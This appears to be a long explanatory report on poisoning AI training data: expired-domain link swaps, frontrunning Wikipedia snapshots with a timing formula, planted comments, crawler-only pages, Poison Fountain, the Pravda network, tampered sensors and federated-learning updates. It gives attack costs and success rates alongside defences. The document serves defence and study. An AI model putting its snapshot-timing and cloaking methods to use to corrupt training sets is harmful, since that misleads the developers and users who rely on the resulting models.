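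The remedy is to check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original image, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Checking remains optional because it also rejects images with harmless changes, and would have left only a third of CC-3M's images.

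Some later lists had hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images with a hash for each image. The documentation describes the hash as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to use CommonPool has to scrape the images from the web again, so the hash helps only if their software checks it.

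LAION reissued its largest dataset in 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, after researchers found links to images of child abuse in the original. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry includes a hash of the image file. An earlier version of LAION-5B also had hashes, but LAION computed them from the image's web address and caption, so they stay the same when someone swaps the image.

LAION removed 2,236 links from the reissued list, so anyone who downloads the new version gets the correction. Developers with an older copy have to compare it with the new list and delete the links that LAION removed.

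LAION continues to publish lists of links, now for video and music as well as images. Its *Open by default* describes a dataset with 1.3 billion video addresses, and its *News & releases* announces another with 12 million YouTube links. Expired domains are less of a concern for YouTube links, because an attacker can't buy YouTube's domain when an uploader abandons a video. YouTube also gives each new upload its own address, which makes it hard to replace one video with another.

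In its May 2025 guidance, the NSA still called split-view poisoning a viable threat and gave COYO-700M as an example of a dataset that an attacker could poison for $60. That figure comes from the 2022 and 2023 measurements, so it doesn't show what an attack would cost in 2025. COYO-700M was not one of the six datasets that added cryptographic hashes. Its perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes such a check.

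NSA also advises curators to download their own lists again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed. For a dataset like LAION-400M, that would have meant removing or flagging 175 million images after five months. Users can't easily do these checks themselves either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single organisation can practically vet outside datasets in full.

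The largest image lists now offer a way to detect swapped images, but it protects a training set only if the developer turns the check on when downloading the images. A developer who needs as many images as possible has a reason to leave it off.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia's domain is unlikely to lapse, and volunteers undo much of the site's vandalism within minutes. If an attacker changed a painkiller's dose at a random moment, volunteers would probably undo the edit long before anyone copied the page.

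But a snapshot preserves each article as it stood when it was copied. If the false dose is there at that moment, it stays in the file even if an editor corrects the live article five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for a malicious edit timed to land just before the copy. The effect can last for years because developers reuse old snapshots, as the Olmo 3 team did with their 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

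When the team studied the process in 2022, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in numerical order. A snapshot took nearly a day, so knowing when it began was not enough to predict when a particular article's turn would come. However, the programs worked at almost the same pace each time, and Wikimedia published their progress live. An article's place in the previous snapshot therefore gave a good estimate for the next one:

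predicted copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the previous snapshot − start of the previous snapshot)

A program that had reached the painkiller article nine hours into the previous snapshot would probably reach it about nine hours into this one.

Wikimedia did not publish when it copied each article, so the researchers estimated the times from the public record of edits. Wikimedia must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first one that doesn't. Those two edits could be days apart, but the programs copied articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the range. The estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the estimate made afterwards. The team added the two errors and assumed that an attacker could predict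 the true time to within an hour.

### What the 6.5% figure means

The researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a study, so they instead examined every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions from standard words in the editors' comments. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they appeared to undo. The real delays were probably longer, because the team assumed that each reversion undid the most recent edit, and the vandalism might have been older.

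A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the article has been copied, or if somebody reverts it before then. The researchers weren't certain when each article was copied, so they assumed the worst case for the attacker. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and as reverted if somebody undid it before the latest possible one. On those assumptions, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the English snapshot. This is much lower than 32% mainly because the researchers' assumptions were so cautious.

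The NSA presents this lower bound as a maximum, writing that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". To affect that share at the estimated success rate, an attacker would have to edit every article, each at its own time, within about a day. Carlini and colleagues think such rates are unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals' IP addresses. They also used hindsight to choose the best timing adjustment, which a real attacker could only approximate. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and someone who kept restoring a false claim would have a better chance.

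The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit gets into a snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 altered articles into one snapshot, which is the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. That many malicious edits would be hard to hide on English Wikipedia. Spreading them over several snapshots would be less conspicuous, but a developer who used only one snapshot would get only some of the altered articles.

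The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got lower bounds from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them, an attacker would have had a better chance of success than in English. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. The risk in other languages is a particular concern because multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

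An edition with a low figure may still be vulnerable. Some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, have so few edits that the researchers couldn't determine exactly when the copying happened, so their cautious method gives a very low bound. They also compiled lists of words for "revert" in each language without being active contributors to any edition. The ranking of individual languages is therefore less reliable than the general finding that many are at least as exposed as English.

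### Random order or a waiting period

Frontrunning only works if the attacker can predict when a page will be copied accurately enough to edit it just beforehand, before moderators can revert the change. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways for Wikimedia to remove that advantage.

Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, so an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day to be certain of success. Reversions took 2.5 hours on average, so an edit would be live for about a tenth of the day, and the team estimates that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles. If the remaining 10.5% is compared with the 32% of reversions that took longer than an hour, random ordering would cut the attacker's success rate by about two-thirds. This is a fairer comparison than with the 6.5% success rate estimated without any defence, which is lower than 10.5% but is a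 deliberately low estimate.

Alternatively, Wikimedia could delay releasing the copy and apply corrections that arrive in the meantime. Half of the reversions in the study happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, so extending the delay from five minutes to a day would cut the surviving vandalism by four-fifths. Wikimedia would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker might otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

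Both estimates assume that somebody notices the bad edit and that it stays reverted. Random order works less well if an attacker uses several accounts to put the edit back. Both defences are weaker for obscure articles and for languages with few moderators, where vandalism can survive much longer than average. Neither helps against a change that looks correct to a human reader. If nobody notices that the painkiller's dose is wrong, the attacker doesn't have to time the edit, and the error can enter one snapshot after another.

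### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed how it produces its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision of 12 January 2026 to publish a new kind of export and stop the mid-month copies. Some users found out when the run planned for 20 January didn't start. In their discussion, the engineers recommended the new files as more stable and didn't mention poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

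Monthly copies give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the schedule is still public. A bad edit that gets in also stays in the latest copy longer, because the next one is a month away.

The new export is a bigger change because Wikimedia builds it from a continuous stream of edits instead of going through the articles afresh each time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes a design in which software compares the most recent day's edits with the main database every day, and the entire history every month. This catches edits that the stream missed or recorded wrongly, but it would not catch vandalism, because a vandal's edit is a genuine entry in the database.

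The prediction formula relies on the old article-by-article procedure, so it may not work for the new files. Frontrunning won't necessarily be harder, though. If the export records every article as it stood at a single cut-off, an attacker who knows the cut-off only has to time edits for that moment.

Wikimedia has also added SHA-256 hashes for the new files, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes. A developer can use them to confirm that a download, especially one from a mirror site, matches the file Wikimedia published. But the hash will still match if the false dose was in the article when Wikimedia made the file.

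The old procedure is still in use. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* labels the older text files as deprecated and directs users to the new exports. But in the January discussion, an engineer said the deprecation applied only to the files covering every page or every past version. Wikimedia had no plan to stop producing the smaller file of articles, templates and related pages, which is more convenient for a training set.

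Developers willing to process the larger files could create their own waiting period. Wikimedia's full-history export includes past versions of each article as well as the current one, so a developer could choose the latest version of each article that had gone at least a day without being reverted. The training set would be slightly less up to date, but it would exclude an edit made an hour before the snapshot.

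## Ordinary web pages gathered by crawlers

Link lists and Wikipedia snapshots let an attacker know in advance what a dataset will contain. A general crawl is less predictable, because its operator chooses which pages to fetch and developers later discard most of them. But many more people can add text to it, because anyone can set up a website and many sites let strangers post on their pages.

### From fetched page to training text

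A crawler begins with a list of addresses, fetches each page and adds the links it finds there to the list. It should first read the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists pages that particular crawlers should not fetch, but nothing forces it to comply. Common Crawl saves the HTML that the web server sends but doesn't run the programs embedded in it, so the archive is missing anything that a browser would load by running them.

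Like the Olmo 3 team, other developers then extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates, but their rules differ. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw pages from Common Crawl's 2026 releases through their reconstructions of the pipelines behind three public datasets. C4's pipeline kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%, or about four pages. Much of the loss was due to language, since only 28.1% of the pages were in English.

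These steps filter pages by form without checking whether they are true, and their results often differ. When the team tested the documentation of seven open-source software projects, C4's pipeline kept 55.3% of it and FineWeb's kept 0.3%. Whether a planted text gets through therefore depends heavily on which pipeline processes it.

### A comment on someone else's page

Graf and colleagues got their estimate of how often a planted comment reaches a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

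0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 0.034 is the share of crawled pages with comments, measured by scanning 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. The 0.719 is the share of planted comments that remained after text extraction. To measure it, the researchers took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with questions and answers averaging about 38 words. They then extracted the text with the tool the Olmo 3 team used.

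The 0.055 is the share of those pages that passed Olmo 3's filters. The rules about form kept 28.8% of them, the English filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Removing duplicates made no difference.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 documents into the training set, enough for the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

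The figure of 190,000 attempts assumes that the attacker picks crawled pages at random, including the 96.6% that have no comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need far fewer. Each comment that appeared on a page would have about a 4% chance of reaching the training set, so getting 250 documents into it would take roughly 6,300 comments.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it would be. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming the sites and their users. Their calculation starts with a page that the crawler has already fetched and where the comment has already appeared. On a real site, a spam filter or a moderator might delete the comment, or the crawler might not come back.

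Many sites also require an account. Of the 372,883 pages with comments that the team examined, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without one. An attacker without accounts who tried pages at random would need more than 800,000 attempts. The team confirmed that automated posting works, but only on its own copies of WordPress, which it set to allow anonymous comments.

The wording of a comment had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds based on the filters' verdicts, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate. The filters score whole pages, so a few dozen words seldom change the result, and a bad comment on a good page usually gets in with it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers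 extract comments separately so that they can drop them or filter them more strictly.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements don't reach the training text, even though anyone can pay a network to place them on thousands of sites. For each advertisement, the HTML that Common Crawl saves contains only an empty slot and a program that holds an auction to fill it when a browser opens the page. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl.

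The researchers then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the embedded programs as a browser would. Most of the advertising slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, whose contents the browser hides from the page around it. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser. Advertising networks isolate advertisements this way for their own reasons, so the protection for training data is accidental. It doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves and which the study left out.

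Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how much poison this removes, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters, like those in the gibberish attack, survived in 1.2% of documents. Text that repeated a question word for word survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answers did in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

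Rewriting would therefore remove most backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it would probably keep a wrong painkiller dose if the sentence around it read normally. The trigger also stays in the data if the developer trains on the original page as well as the rewritten copy.

### Pages that only crawlers see

Each request to a website includes the name of the program making it, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's crawler, and the server can send different replies to different programs. Someone who controlled the pharmacist's web server could send the correct dose to browsers and a wrong one to crawlers. The only evidence would be in the crawler's stored copy, so neither the pharmacist nor a developer's employee who opened the page to check it would notice.

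Most sites that treat crawlers differently do so to protect themselves. Heavy crawling can slow a site or take it offline, as Techdirt reported in June 2026, and many publishers object to AI companies using their work. The simplest response is to block the crawlers. More than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

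Other sites use a tarpit, software that leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues tested a crawler on a tarpit called Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of the same size. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests.

Tarpits are meant to waste crawlers' time, but some of their nonsense gets into archives. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 550 different pages from two tarpits whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit. A search of 443 million FineWeb documents, taken from two crawls in 2025, found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. About one such page was expected, because those crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages and FineWeb's pipeline keeps about 3% of them.

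A different tarpit, built by a blogger, did far better, with FineWeb's pipeline keeping 69.1% of its pages. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit and changed one property of its pages at a time, the survival rate ranged from zero to 91.9%, though the text was always meaningless. A low survival rate for one tarpit is therefore weak evidence that filters will remove another's pages.

A developer could look for pages that show crawlers and browsers different versions by fetching each address twice, once under the crawler's name and once under a browser's. This would probably work on many sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that news sites that refuse AI crawlers identify them only by the name they declare. But a crawler that poses as a browser also gets into sites whose owners have refused it permission, so a developer who wants to respect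 those refusals can't use the check on those sites.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which became publicly known in January 2026, is an effort to damage AI models by corrupting the data that crawlers collect. The people behind it write on their website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which returns text and code containing deliberate errors.

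*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a claim from The Register, a technology news site, that members of the Poison Fountain project work for major US AI companies. The claim comes from an anonymous member, so it is weak evidence about who belongs to the project. Even if it's true, the project's method uses public web pages and needs no access to an employer's data. Zhang and colleagues found signs of a small core group on Reddit, where the developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own forum.

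The evidence of the service's effect covers only what crawlers collect, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models on that material. In August 2026 they gathered 2,000 responses from the service and checked 322 by hand. They found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of the responses they checked, but could identify no errors in the rest of the supposed poison.

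Common Crawl stored just 14 documents from the service's own address in the first half of 2026, and had no record of an independent site that the researchers checked. It could well hold more of the service's text. That text would be hard to find because participating sites deliver it under their own addresses, and the service writes a new response to every request, so there is no fixed wording to search for. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected some too, but the companies don't publish what their crawlers store.

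Once collected, Poison Fountain's text passed DCLM-baseline's filters 0.1% of the time, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. When it failed, it did so because it resembled technical documentation, and genuine documentation failed the same rule even more often. Its code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for source code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 draws on public code repositories instead of web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

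Fourteen documents is far below 250, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are varied, and correct text elsewhere in the training data contradicts many of them. They probably act more like noise than like a backdoor. If so, the project would need far more participating sites to do noticeable harm.

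### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to the broadcaster DW, NewsGuard put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 48.2% debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*.

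Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged these findings. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the disinformation. The Pravda network was cited in 8% of all answers, and just four answers used those links to support a false claim.

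Later audits have found both low and high rates of Kremlin narratives in chatbot answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models and found few that matched those narratives. GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, found many in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), when it asked two models about subjects that mainstream news had barely covered.

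| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers | Share repeating the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, in three wordings each | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, from widely debunked claims to very obscure ones | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | nearly 90,000 | under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |
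| GDI | Contested claims on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, though the auditors also tested different models and counted answers differently. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to what someone asking about Ukraine will usually see. GDI's result shows how badly a chatbot can do when the only pages on a subject come from propagandists.

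### Live search or training?

These audits measured what chatbots answer, which is different from what they learned in training. A chatbot with web search can find an article published that morning and repeat it. The article becomes part of the model's input for that answer but doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends if the article disappears from the search results. A claim learned in training persists without search, and removing it may require further training.

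How quickly a chatbot picks up a new web page can help show whether it learned the page in pretraining or retrieved it while answering. In early February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a deliberately false article on a personal website about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist. By 25 February, the chatbot Grok could describe the article and explain that it was fake, according to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Pretraining a new model on the article and releasing it would normally take much longer.

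In another case of false text turning up in search, members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI models spread a story that the US vice president had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reports that DuckDuckGo's AI-written search results then included the claim that both the president and the vice president had died of it. The group got false information to an AI model through search, without having to get anything into a training set.

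Accounts of the Pravda network often blur the distinction between training data and pages that a chatbot retrieves through search. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, says the network's main aim appears to be flooding training data. The model's developers removed the network's domains from their training set as a precaution.

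All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to narrow questions that closely matched its articles. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had succeeded in influencing the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. They conclude that the chatbots cited the network because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

This is good evidence that the citations came from live search, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist could choose obscure subjects because nobody else writes about them, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. It also doesn't rule out an effect through training, which would probably also be strongest on obscure subjects because the training data contains little to contradict a false claim about them. A better test would ask a model the same questions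 with search turned off, then look for the network's articles in its training data.

Government-controlled text reaches training sets in large quantities. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media outlets supplied up to 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in FineWeb. Those outlets publish openly, unlike a covert network, but the figure shows that a few organised publishers can account for a large share of a smaller language's training data.

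### What remains when publishers block crawlers

Reputable news sites are now much more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

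Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. At the time of the study, 17% of the working sites on the two lists were misinformation sites. If a crawler obeyed every refusal, misinformation sites would make up about a quarter of the sites it could still copy. This estimate counts each site once, whatever its size, and the lists leave out the many sites with middling ratings. It indicates the direction and rough scale of the change, but not how many false pages a real dataset contains.

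Publishers' refusals to be crawled don't affect every developer equally. Common Crawl's archive may still hold copies made before a publisher refused, but these go out of date. Some developers can pay for access. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found news outlets that barred all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose operator had a licensing agreement with them. A university or small company that relies on free crawls has no similar way to get recent journalism.

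Blocking can also create data voids in live search. ChatGPT-User is the program that fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied blocked it, compared with only 6.5% of sites across the web.

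## Data from sensors and connected devices

A sensor records whatever happens around it, so a person can put false data into a training set without touching a computer, for example by warming a thermometer. A reading usually passes through the sensor, the device's software, a gateway and cloud storage. The gateway is a nearby machine that forwards readings over the internet, and in a home it may be just the Wi-Fi router. Different people can change the reading at each of these points.

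### From factory air to a pollution model

In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues imagine a regulator that installs air sensors around factories. Gateways combine the readings and send them to the cloud, where the regulator trains a model to learn how each chemical affects air quality. A factory manager who wants lenient rules could release a harmful chemical beside the sensors on days when the city's air should be very good. The training data would then pair high readings with clean air, and the model would fail to learn that the chemical does harm.

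Private individuals own many of the sensors in large outdoor air-monitoring networks. Chung and Rohr (2026), in *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, counted 17,474 outdoor sensors across the United States that had shared data publicly through PurpleAir, a low-cost brand. The US Environmental Protection Agency includes PurpleAir readings in its national Fire and Smoke Map. Nobody formally oversees or maintains the sensors, so an owner could move one next to a barbecue or cover its inlet.

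Software then converts the sensor's signal into a concentration of fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre, and analysts correct the result for known errors. Chung and Rohr used a standard US formula:

corrected reading = 0.52 × raw reading − 0.085 × relative humidity + 5.71

Correcting a raw particle reading of 40 for 50% humidity gives about 22. If somebody keeps the humidity sensor damp so that it reads 90%, the corrected figure falls to about 19, although the particle count is the same. An attacker can therefore change the corrected reading by tampering with the humidity sensor, which the model's developer may not think to check.

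In *On the Security and Data Integrity of Low-Cost Sensor Networks* (2018), Luo, Zhang and colleagues examined a popular air-monitoring system, which they did not name, and found that its weak point was the network link. The sensors sent their readings unencrypted, and the company's server identified each one by a hardware address that wasn't secret. An intruder on the owner's home network could change readings on their way out, and an attacker elsewhere could submit invented readings that appeared to come from someone else's sensor. The researchers concluded that an attacker could have falsified data from every sensor in the system, though they tested this only on sensors they had bought. They reported the problem to the company. Encryption would have protected the link, but an intruder who had taken over a sensor's software could still have falsified its readings.

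Once the readings are in the cloud, the network's staff can change them, as can anyone who has stolen an operator's account. Other organisations may handle the data too. *A model for rapid PM2.5 exposure estimates in wildfire conditions* describes software that gets PurpleAir readings through OpenAQ, a non-profit that collects air-quality data from around the world. The software's developers warn that nobody validates the sensors and that some may be in unsuitable places.

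Developers can discard implausible readings, but genuine readings also vary widely. Chung and Rohr removed readings above 100 micrograms because such values usually come from wildfire smoke and they wanted to study ordinary days. A developer who used the same rule would delete many true readings from a wildfire and keep a false reading of 60 micrograms.

Comparing neighbouring sensors is not a reliable check for tampering, because their readings can differ without it. When Chung and Rohr compared a PurpleAir sensor with an official monitor about 100 metres away, the daily readings had a correlation of only 0.23. This was a single pair near an airport, where the air changes quickly.

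### Five million wrists

Wearers of the Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices behind SensorFM can change what the sensors measure. Someone could add steps by shaking the watch, or lend it to a fitter friend. This would hardly matter in pretraining, where each wearer contributed at most ten of the 50 million weeks of data. It could matter more in the smaller labelled datasets. One of these, which included blood tests, had 1,655 people, so each person made up 0.06% of it. To join that study, people needed at least three months of earlier Fitbit data, with the device worn on at least 75% of those days. This requirement would make it slow to invent participants.

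The manufacturer can change far more data than any wearer, because its software turns the sensor signals into heart rates, sleep stages and blood-oxygen levels. Narayanswamy and colleagues describe a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from the optical signal, so part of SensorFM's training data is another model's output. A faulty or malicious update to this software could alter millions of people's readings at once. Subtracting the dataset's mean would cancel an error that shifted every reading of one feature by the same amount, but not an error that affected only some watch models or only part of the year.

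Outsiders have little chance of finding such an error because, as *OpenMHC* (2026) points out, companies own the largest wearable datasets and don't release them. The project offers its own dataset to qualified researchers, but it covers only 11,894 people.

### When a signed reading is false

A sensor can digitally sign each reading, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this data. In the design that Baracaldo and colleagues discuss, the key depends on tiny physical differences between chips, so another device can't forge it. If anyone changes the reading on the network or in the cloud, the signature no longer matches.

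But the device signs whatever it measures. In the factory example, the sensor correctly measured a chemical that was in the air beside it. The reading is misleading because the developer takes it to represent ordinary emissions, and the signature can't show that somebody released the chemical on purpose. An intruder who controls the device's software may even invent the reading, and the device may still sign it.

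A signature identifies the device that sent a reading, so a developer can remove all data from a suspect device. When people carry the devices, this identification conflicts with their privacy. *A Secure and Portable Multi-Sensor Module for Distributed Air Pollution Monitoring* (Kolumban-Antal, Lasak and colleagues, 2020) uses group signatures, which show that a reading came from a genuine member of the network without revealing the member's identity to everybody who checks.

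### Tampering outside the laboratory

On the evening of 6 April 2026, the temperature at the French weather service's station at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Each jump set the day's maximum, which the betting site Polymarket used to settle bets on the weather in Paris. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a $21,398 profit from a $119 bet on the second day, and that no other station in the area recorded the spike. The weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the police. People online suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter, but the police had not confirmed a method when these reports appeared.

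Airport stations also supply training data. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained its forecasting model of the same name partly on readings from about 5,000 of them. The version in use was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, so its training period includes both spikes. There is no public evidence that the false readings were in the training set or affected a forecast.

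The developers' filters might have missed both spikes. The filters removed readings that the data's suppliers had flagged as bad, and readings more than 5°C away from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from many kinds of observation. If ERA5 matched the true temperature, the April 15 spike would have been right at the 5°C limit and the earlier one within it.

Two short spikes at one station would probably have had little effect. Google also separately trained the part of the model that predicts station temperatures and kept the rest fixed, so false station readings could affect the rest only if they had also entered the gridded weather records used to train it. A thermometer that read one degree too warm for years could pass the same filter and would probably harm local forecasts more.

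People noticed the Paris spikes quickly because they had money at stake. Traders questioned the results, and one of the meteorologists who reported the readings runs a company that certifies insurance policies tied to that station. Few sensors that supply training data get this much scrutiny.

Factory owners have tampered with sensors on a larger scale. By October 2021, Chinese authorities had handled 270 cases involving major polluters' automatic monitoring data and imposed more than 49 million yuan in fines, according to Enviliance's *China’s MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data*. One company in Guangdong had changed how samples entered its instruments and altered the monitoring devices.

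China has responded with physical security and new rules. China Daily (2020) reported that each of the country's 1,436 national air-quality stations had four cameras and that unauthorised entry set off an alarm. A regulation in force since January 2026 covers data from the sampling point to the final record, according to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (2026).

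Outside the laboratory, companies have falsified real readings to avoid regulation, and somebody in Paris apparently did so to win a bet. There is no evidence that anyone in these cases was trying to influence an AI model, or that a model changed as a result.

### Federated learning

Google collected the Fitbit readings in one place to train SensorFM. In federated learning, the readings stay on the devices, and the developer never receives them. A server sends the current model to a group of devices, and each one trains its copy on its own data. The device then sends back an update, which is the change in the model's weights from this training. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round.

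The developer also can't look for outliers in the readings or compare one device's data with another's, because the server receives only a long list of numbers from each device. An unusual list could come from tampering or from a user with unusual habits. Some systems use secure aggregation, which hides even these lists and gives the server only their combined total.

An attacker who controls a device can train on false data, or skip the training and send any update they like. Al-Masri (2026) notes in *FedTether* that connected devices are realistic targets because they are cheap, easy to reach and seldom patched. The server usually gives more influence to devices with more data, so an attacker might gain influence by overstating how much data a hijacked device has.

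### One extreme update among ten devices

If ten devices train a model with equal influence, nine uncompromised devices might send updates that would raise one of its weights by 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12, while the tenth, which has been hijacked, sends an update that would lower it by 10.

average = (0.90 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.91

median = (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10

Without the hijacked device, the average would have been 0.10, but the device makes the weight move about nine times as far in the opposite direction. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two, so it stays at 0.10 even if the hijacked device proposes lowering the weight by a million. Attackers who control fewer than half of the devices can't push the median outside the range of the honest proposals.

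Taking the median can also discard honest people's data. Suppose seven wearers sleep at night and their devices send no change to a model weight, while three wearers work night shifts and their devices send an increase of 0.5. The average is 0.15, but the median is zero, so the night workers' data has no effect on the weight in that round.

The server has to see each device's update to calculate a median, but secure aggregation prevents this. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes a defence that doesn't sort or inspect individual updates, and tests it against others. In the paper's tests, one attacker sending random noise among 11 honest devices completely disrupted plain averaging. The median resisted the attack but reached only about 60% accuracy.

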